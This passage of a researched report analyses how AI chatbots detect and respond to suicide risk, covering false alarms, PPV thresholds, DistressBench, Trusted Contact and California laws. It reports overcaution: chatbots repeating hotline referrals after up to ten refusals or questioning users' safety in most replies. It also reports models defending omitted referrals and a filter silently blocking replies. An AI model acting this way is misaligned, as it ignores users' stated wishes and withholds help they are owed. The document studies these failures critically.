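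Students who write about grief, depression or violent books would get more false alarms than other students. After a false alarm, an adult with authority over the student may read something the student meant for a friend or hadn't finished writing. Students can't easily switch to another school account, so the natural way to avoid further flags is to stop writing about those subjects on it.

### Unequal errors and unequal consequences

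As the previous section described, suicide prediction models can be less accurate for some racial groups. But even a detector with the same error rate for every group could harm one group more, because a false alarm can have worse consequences for its members.

In Maryland, Black residents are nearly 32% of the population but 64% of the deaths in police encounters counted by the ACLU of Maryland, which is nearly four times the rate for other residents. The count covers all deaths in police encounters, so the ratio for mental health calls alone could be higher or lower. In Allegheny County, Black people are 13.5% of residents and about 27% of those evaluated for commitment. This could be because Black residents have greater need or worse access to earlier care, or because others are more ready to report them as dangerous. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

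A developer that checks only whether false alarms are equally common in each group would miss differences in how much harm they cause. These differences are probably small if a false alarm leads to a helpline banner, but if it leads to a police visit, one group could suffer several times as much harm as another at the same false alarm rate.

### Unneeded crisis responses in conversation

Most false alarms from a chatbot affect only what it says to the user. A widow who writes that she wishes she were with her husband may get a hotline number instead of a reply about him. Outright refusals of harmless requests were very rare in Anthropic's tests. But a test that only measures refusals would miss a chatbot that answered the widow in the detached tone of a safety notice, or one that helped a novelist with a scene but ended each reply with a hotline number.

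In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots to measure what happens when a user doesn't want a referral. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help up to 10 times, then asked to change the subject and talked about medieval history. Because all of these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, they were not false alarms. But some expressed only a passive wish to be dead. A person who has had such thoughts for years might say the same, and may already have a therapist and know the hotline number.

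Every chatbot recommended outside help at first. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 out of 10 refusals. In 27% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending help after the tenth refusal. GPT-5.6 Luna asked about the user's safety in 91% of its replies after the change of subject, so a user who wanted to talk about the Middle Ages would have had to keep answering or ignoring that question.

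The severity of the disclosure made surprisingly little difference to this persistence. Chatbots continued for 1.26 more refusals when the user expressed some intent to act than when the user expressed a passive wish. They also rarely asked what stood in the way of seeking help, doing so in 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek it after a refusal. The answer could distinguish a user who already has a therapist from one who is afraid that the hotline will send the police.

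Repeating the referral less often may not be an improvement. The chatbots that stopped repeating it soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could encourage dependence. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped sooner. Nepal and colleagues consider this a possible step backward, but it could be a relief to users who didn't need the referral.

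The study doesn't show how real people react. Its users never became annoyed, closed the chat or decided to hide their thoughts next time, and the chatbots ran without the instructions and safety features of consumer apps. An experiment could randomly vary how often a chatbot repeats its referral, then ask users whether they felt heard and whether they had contacted anyone. That would be much more informative than another count of hotline messages.

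### The cost of missed cases

A system that raises fewer flags does less of this harm but misses more people who need help. Trained staff also miss many cases. van Gelderen and colleagues cite an analysis of patients leaving psychiatric hospitals in which 60% of those who later died by suicide would have been classed as low risk. They also describe a review of suicides within a week of discharge, which identified the lack of a standardized risk assessment as a significant contributor. The review covered only deaths, so it can't show how often patients survived after an equally poor assessment.

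Sending people home isn't automatically safe either. In another study, people discharged from an emergency department after a suicide attempt died by suicide at 54 times the rate of the general public. The confidence interval runs from 6 to 196 times, so the estimate is based on very few deaths, but even the low end is a large increase.

The harm of missing someone in danger depends on the help they would have received. If the association Ross and colleagues found between hospital admission and later suicide attempts is causal, admitting 1,000 veterans who had attempted suicide within the past day would lead to 69 to 96 fewer of them attempting again within a year. A chatbot could therefore do serious harm by overlooking a user's statement that they tried to kill themselves last night, even if hospital admission doesn't help most people with suicidal thoughts.

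Less drastic help may also prevent attempts. *Beyond risk* cites a meta-analysis in which a single session, typically to make a safety plan and arrange further care, was linked to about 30% fewer later attempts. If 1,000 people each had a 12% chance of attempting suicide within a year, as the veterans did, missing all of them would mean about 36 attempts that a session each might have prevented. People who didn't need the session would lose an hour or so, a much smaller harm than a mistaken police visit or commitment.

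Institutions don't always weigh the two errors by how much harm they do. A death after a missed warning can lead to a lawsuit, whereas a person who loses a job after an unnecessary commitment is much less likely to attract attention. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that such pressures may lead physicians to commit too many people. One physician told Welle that he rarely finished an evaluation feeling certain of his decision.

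## Choosing what a chatbot does with a flag

A flag can lead to anything from a gentler reply to a police visit. To choose among these responses, a developer needs to compare the good each one does for a person in crisis with the harm it does to someone who isn't.

### The action threshold

Let *B* be the benefit of a response to a person in crisis, and *H* the harm to a person flagged by mistake, measured on the same scale. The PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so acting on every flag does more good than harm if

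PPV × *B* > (1 − PPV) × *H*

Solving for the PPV gives

PPV > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Suppose a hotline banner does 100 units of good for a person in crisis and 1 unit of harm, a moment's annoyance, to anyone else. Showing it does more good than harm on average if the PPV exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If sending emergency services does 100 units of good for a person in crisis and 50 units of harm to anyone else, the PPV needs to exceed 50/150, or about 33%. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

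| Response | Benefit to a person in crisis | Harm to anyone else | PPV needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline banner | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Hotline banner that only 1 person in 20 uses | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Emergency dispatch | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Emergency dispatch, if false alarms do more harm | 100 | 200 | 67% |

The same detector can be accurate enough for one response and far too inaccurate for another, which is why the thresholds proposed for suicide prediction ranged from under 1% to 80%. If 0.05% of messages are crises and the Verily filter is as accurate as it was on the company's own test messages, its PPV would be about 6%, which is enough for the banner in the first row but not for a dispatch. If it is only as accurate as it was on the harder public dataset, its PPV would be 0.35%, which is too low even for the banner unless the banner's benefit is at least 285 times its harm.

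The second row shows that *B* has to include the people who ignore the response. If a hotline has a benefit of 100 for someone who calls it, but only 1 person in 20 calls, the average benefit is 5.

A developer should also apply the threshold to each level of risk separately, not to the average across all flags. Suppose a detector raises 100 flags that each have a 62% chance of being correct and 100 that each have a 6% chance. The overall PPV is 34%, just above the threshold for a dispatch. Sending help to all 200 people would do 200 units of net good, while sending it only to the first 100 would do 4,300, because the other 100 dispatches do far more harm than good.

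The formula leaves out harm to people who are never flagged, such as those who stop mentioning suicidal thoughts because they fear a police visit. If that harm is *D* units per flag, the threshold rises to (*H* + *D*) / (*H* + *B*). With *D* = 30, a dispatch would need a PPV of 53% instead of 33%.

### A more careful reply

The mildest response is for the chatbot to change what it says. All the major chatbots do this when the model itself detects a sign of danger. Transluce found that newer models respond much better than older ones when a user is obviously in crisis.

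In October 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an article in TIME, reported on research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The research is apparently *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician edited and approved a list of what a good reply should do. Three AI judges then checked the final replies of 25 models against these lists.

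The median model did 71% of what the clinicians wanted, weighted by importance, and the best model did 88%. In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one step toward getting the user help, such as naming a specific crisis service.

Missing one of those steps is much less serious than offering no help. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that models offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. The other 5.5% amount to about 2% of all conversations in which models recognized the crisis (35.3% × 5.5%). TIME's phrase "frequently fail" is accurate only by the stricter standard.

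The judges could see the whole conversation but scored only the final reply, so a model that gave a hotline number early on and didn't repeat it could lose credit. That penalty may be fair in a long conversation, but these conversations had at most five user messages, and a number from two messages earlier would still be on the screen.

Scores also barely changed with urgency, from 70.0% when users were planning to harm themselves to 71.9% when they were acting on those plans. The replies may still have differed, because the clinicians could ask for more in urgent cases, but the models fell about as far short of the clinicians' expectations at both levels of urgency.

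The models seem capable of most of the steps they missed. In a follow-up test, Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies beside one that met a criterion they had failed. When told the criterion, the models could usually tell which reply met it, but otherwise they tended to prefer their own. When their reply lacked a referral or other resource, they explicitly defended the omission 39% of the time. The models may be wrong, or the clinicians may have asked for more than a user needs. The study can't settle this because it had no real users.

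### Banners and hotline numbers

Anthropic's banner on Claude.ai offers users a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call, or resources for their country. The company ThroughLine supplies the contacts from a network covering more than 170 countries. Because the banner also appears for fiction about suicide, many people who see it won't be in crisis. Showing it to them is reasonable if it barely inconveniences them, but Anthropic hasn't published how many people use the banner or whether it helps those who do.

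Research on other referrals gives some reason to doubt that a banner will get people to seek help. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that when people searching online about suicide see a crisis line, only a minority call it. Programs that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes toward it but, on average, have not changed their behavior. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be the least willing to seek help, so a banner may help them least.

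Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29, had confided in ChatGPT for months but hadn't told her parents, best friend or therapist how serious her condition was. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot recommended the 988 hotline, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained person.

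In the October 2026 study by Nepal and colleagues, simulated users kept declining outside help, and chatbots recommended it again in 54% of conversations after the user had changed the subject. The odds were about ten times as high when the user had expressed some intent to act as when the user had expressed only a passive wish to be dead. Severity therefore affected whether chatbots returned to the subject much more than it affected how long they persisted at first.

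The models also differed in how often they asked about the user's safety. After a refusal, the four Claude models asked in nearly every reply but rarely recommended outside help again. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but, once the subject had changed, asked about safety in fewer than 1% of its replies.

The second referral probably has a smaller *B* than the first, because the user has already seen the number and said no. Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople to persuade a suicidal person to accept help, partly by finding out what is stopping them. Another referral could be more useful if the chatbot asked about those obstacles instead of just repeating the number, but nobody has tested this with real chatbot users.

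### Switching models and blocking replies

A chatbot can also pass a sensitive conversation to a different model. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported that OpenAI was beginning to send conversations in which it detected signs of acute distress to reasoning models like GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI said apply its safety guidelines more consistently. A false alarm has little effect on the user, perhaps a slower reply or a change in tone, so a low PPV is acceptable.

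Switching helps only if the second model handles these conversations better, and an update to either model can change that. In the GPT-5.1 comparison described earlier, the original GPT-5 Thinking failed 53% of a hard set on mental health, while the October 2025 version of the faster GPT-5 Instant failed only 6%. If OpenAI had still been sending people in crisis from that version to the original GPT-5 Thinking, they might have received worse replies. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of real conversations with and without switching.

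Blocking a reply is easier to get wrong. One model in the DistressBench study returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. This happened in 34% of conversations with a pattern of escalation but in fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide. A test that counts only harmful replies would not count any of these missing replies as failures.

### Human review

Human review can make a weak detector's flags accurate enough for a stronger response. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 flags with a PPV of 6%, so 60 are correct. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, they pass on 54 people in crisis and 47 others. The PPV rises to 53%, which is high enough for the illustrative dispatch. If the detector's PPV is only 0.35%, the same review raises it to just 6%.

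Review also takes time and reduces users' privacy. OpenAI's 2025 estimate implied that 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes reviewing one conversation per user would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers, not counting false alarms.

*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, filed in August 2025, concerns the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. It alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, the month he died. The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not act on the flags and never stopped a conversation, although it could have done so or sent messages to human reviewers.

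These are the family's allegations. A 90% score may mean that a message is very likely to be about self-harm, not that its writer has a 90% chance of being in danger. A scene in a novel could score just as high. Heavy use also produces more false alarms. According to the complaint, Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. If half were his, he would have sent about 2,300 a week at that rate, and a detector with the specificity of Verily's filter would flag about 18 of them even if all were harmless.

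But false alarms don't explain the whole pattern well. According to the complaint, he mentioned suicide 213 times. A reviewer who read a few of the highest-scoring messages could presumably have told whether he was writing fiction. The last image he sent, hours before his death, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. A detector that scores each item separately can miss a danger that would be clear from the user's earlier messages.

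OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' figures could be correct. If so, the chatbot repeated one of the mildest responses more than 100 times, and the company never moved to a stronger one, despite growing evidence that he was in danger and that referrals weren't working.

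A California bill, the PAUSE Act, would require human review for companion chatbots. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the April 2026 version. When a system first detects a credible statement that a user intends or wants to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have to warn the user and show the 988 hotline. If the system detects a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop conversing until a human moderator has reviewed what the user wrote. The bill had reached the state Senate by May 21, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

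Waiting for a second flag is an easy way to reduce false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless messages and a user sends 30 of them in 72 hours. The chance of at least one false flag is 21%, but the chance of at least two is only 2.4%. The improvement would be smaller for someone writing a novel about suicide, because their false flags would come in clusters.

The pause itself is harder to justify. According to the bill's findings, which cite research on crisis counseling, pauses can interrupt rumination and reduce impulsive behavior. But a hotline counselor stays on the line during a pause, while a user whose chatbot goes silent may have told no one else. The April version also replaced a fixed 20-minute pause with one that lasts until a moderator is free.

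### Parents and chosen contacts

OpenAI lets parents link their ChatGPT accounts to those of their teenagers, who must be at least 13. Parents can then receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. According to Axios, the companion chatbot company Character.AI had introduced similar parental controls earlier in 2025. An alert could tell parents about a danger they didn't know about, but it could also expose a private conversation to a parent whom the teenager fears. Alerts only work if the accounts are linked, and Axios expected teenagers to be hard to persuade to link them.

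In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults a similar option. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the process:

1. A user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
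3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes no details or transcripts of the chat.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a help page, says that the feature is for personal accounts and isn't an emergency service. OpenAI also promises not to send a conversation to reviewers for this purpose unless ChatGPT has told the user. The sample message warns the contact that the system may have misread the conversation.

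Several of these choices reduce *H*. The user picks the contact in advance, a person checks the flag, and a mistaken message reveals only that suicide came up. The warning lets users explain themselves to the contact first, though it could also lead them to avoid the subject. *B* may be fairly large, because a friend can visit, call or stay the night. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide, but that guidance doesn't show that this feature does.

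Trusted Contact can help only people who have set it up, and in September 2026 NPR found that it was easy to miss. The reporter, an editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT created an account, and the app didn't mention the feature then either. When asked about it, the voice version replied that the feature might be from another app, and confirmed that it existed only after the reporter insisted. OpenAI said that Trusted Contact didn't yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when a user's typed messages show suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

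OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of the feature but gave no numbers. Suppose 5% of people in serious danger have set it up, the detector catches 80% of them, reviewers confirm 90% of those, and half of the contacts respond in time. The feature then reaches 18 of every 1,000 such people. A perfect detector would raise that to about 23, but doubling enrollment to 10% instead would raise it to 36.

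Experts who spoke to NPR had mixed views. Wilcox said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found it fairly easy to set up. In focus groups run by her organization, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempts wanted to be able to choose someone while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that people who had never confided in anyone would sign up, because people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. The people who enroll may therefore be those who already find it easiest to ask for help. If OpenAI found that they did better than other users, it would be hard to tell how much of the difference came from the feature.

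### The police

According to Axios, OpenAI said in September 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, for privacy reasons. Anthropic's post on user well-being describes its banner but doesn't mention contacting anyone on a user's behalf. California's PAUSE Act would require companies to publish a policy on notifying "appropriate contacts or authorities", but would let them decide what the policy is.

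Keeping the police out of self-harm cases is reasonable because detectors are likely to be inaccurate in ordinary traffic and a police visit can go very badly. The case for this is weaker when a person has checked the flag and the user has described an attempt in progress, because the flag is then likely to be correct and an ambulance could help a great deal.

Trusted Contact offers a partial alternative. Its message asks contacts to call emergency services if they are worried about someone's immediate safety. A friend can phone the user first, and can usually tell much better than a reviewer whether a remark was a joke. But some contacts will be asleep, and others may call the police at once.

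### What California requires companies to report

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), sets a legal minimum for these responses. A company can't offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content that involves suicide or self-harm. It must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish the protocol's details. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

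From July 2027, companies must also report annually how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the state will publish the data. But this count can't show whether a system works. The invented companies below would all report the same number.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 10 million | 200 million |
| Crisis conversations | 100,000 | 10,000 | 400,000 |
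| Referrals issued (the reported number) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Referrals in crisis conversations | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| PPV | 90% | 9% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 22.5% |

Company A's system works well. Company B's refers ten times as many people as it needs to, which may be acceptable for a banner but not for a stronger response. Company C's misses more than three quarters of crisis conversations. The number of conversations that led to a referral would show that C refers people far less often than the others, but not whether it misses more crises or has fewer. It also wouldn't distinguish A from B.

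Year-to-year changes would be just as hard to interpret. The count could rise because the company gained users, lowered its threshold or showed more banners to the same people. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, one user could add more than 100 referrals. The count could fall because the model was missing more crises or users had stopped mentioning them.

The law also gives companies a reason to refer too many people. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, and a missing referral could count as a violation, while an unnecessary one carries no penalty. Unnecessary referrals do little harm if they appear as a banner, but they make a high referral count even weaker evidence of good protection.

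According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Companies would have needed regular independent audits too. Counting detections would have had much the same weakness as counting referrals, but an auditor could have checked how many detections were correct. The final law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts without defining them. It also limits the annual report to the listed items, so a company that wanted to disclose its PPV would have to publish it elsewhere.

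Measuring the PPV wouldn't be expensive. If clinicians read 400 randomly chosen conversations in which a chatbot issued a referral, they could estimate the share that were real crises to within about 5 percentage points. Sensitivity would take more work to measure, because clinicians would also have to search for crises among the conversations without a referral.
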